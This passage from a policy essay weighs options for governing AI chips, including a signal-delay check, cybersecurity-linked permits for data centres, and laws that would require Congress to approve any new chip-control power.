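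Another option is to start with narrow features, adopting the signal-delay check and leaving geofencing out. Governments could later drop the check without replacing any hardware, which makes it one of the more reversible steps. But in a crisis it would do little beyond showing inspectors where to go. It could also start an enforcement-need slope, in which governments add stronger controls to enforce the weaker ones.

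Some preparation involves no control over chips. Ball supports giving large data centres faster federal permits if they meet strict cybersecurity standards. This would make it harder to steal AI models or hijack the computers that run them. It would not give anyone a new way to shut down a customer, but it also would not help governments verify a treaty.

Legislators could also require a new legal decision before each new power. Hodgkins and colleagues would limit the number of chips an owner can connect only "if warranted by the risks and authorized by relevant regulations". Requiring a regulation is a weak safeguard in the United States, because BIS can write one without first asking for public comment. Under Huizenga's June text, the Commerce Department would consult the public and report to Congress on stronger mechanisms, but it could then require them without another vote in Congress.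 The text also leaves the department's other export powers unchanged.

A stricter law would list the permitted powers and require a new act of Congress to add any others. Lawmakers could still make a bad decision, but they would have to debate an expansion openly, and Koops finds that discussion missing in function creep.

How much protection such a law gives depends on what is already in the chips. If makers have shipped a dormant off-switch, a frightened Congress could authorise its use in days. Without one, designing and installing replacement chips would take years after the same vote, which would give owners time to object or find another supplier. The delay would also apply to a government facing a real emergency.
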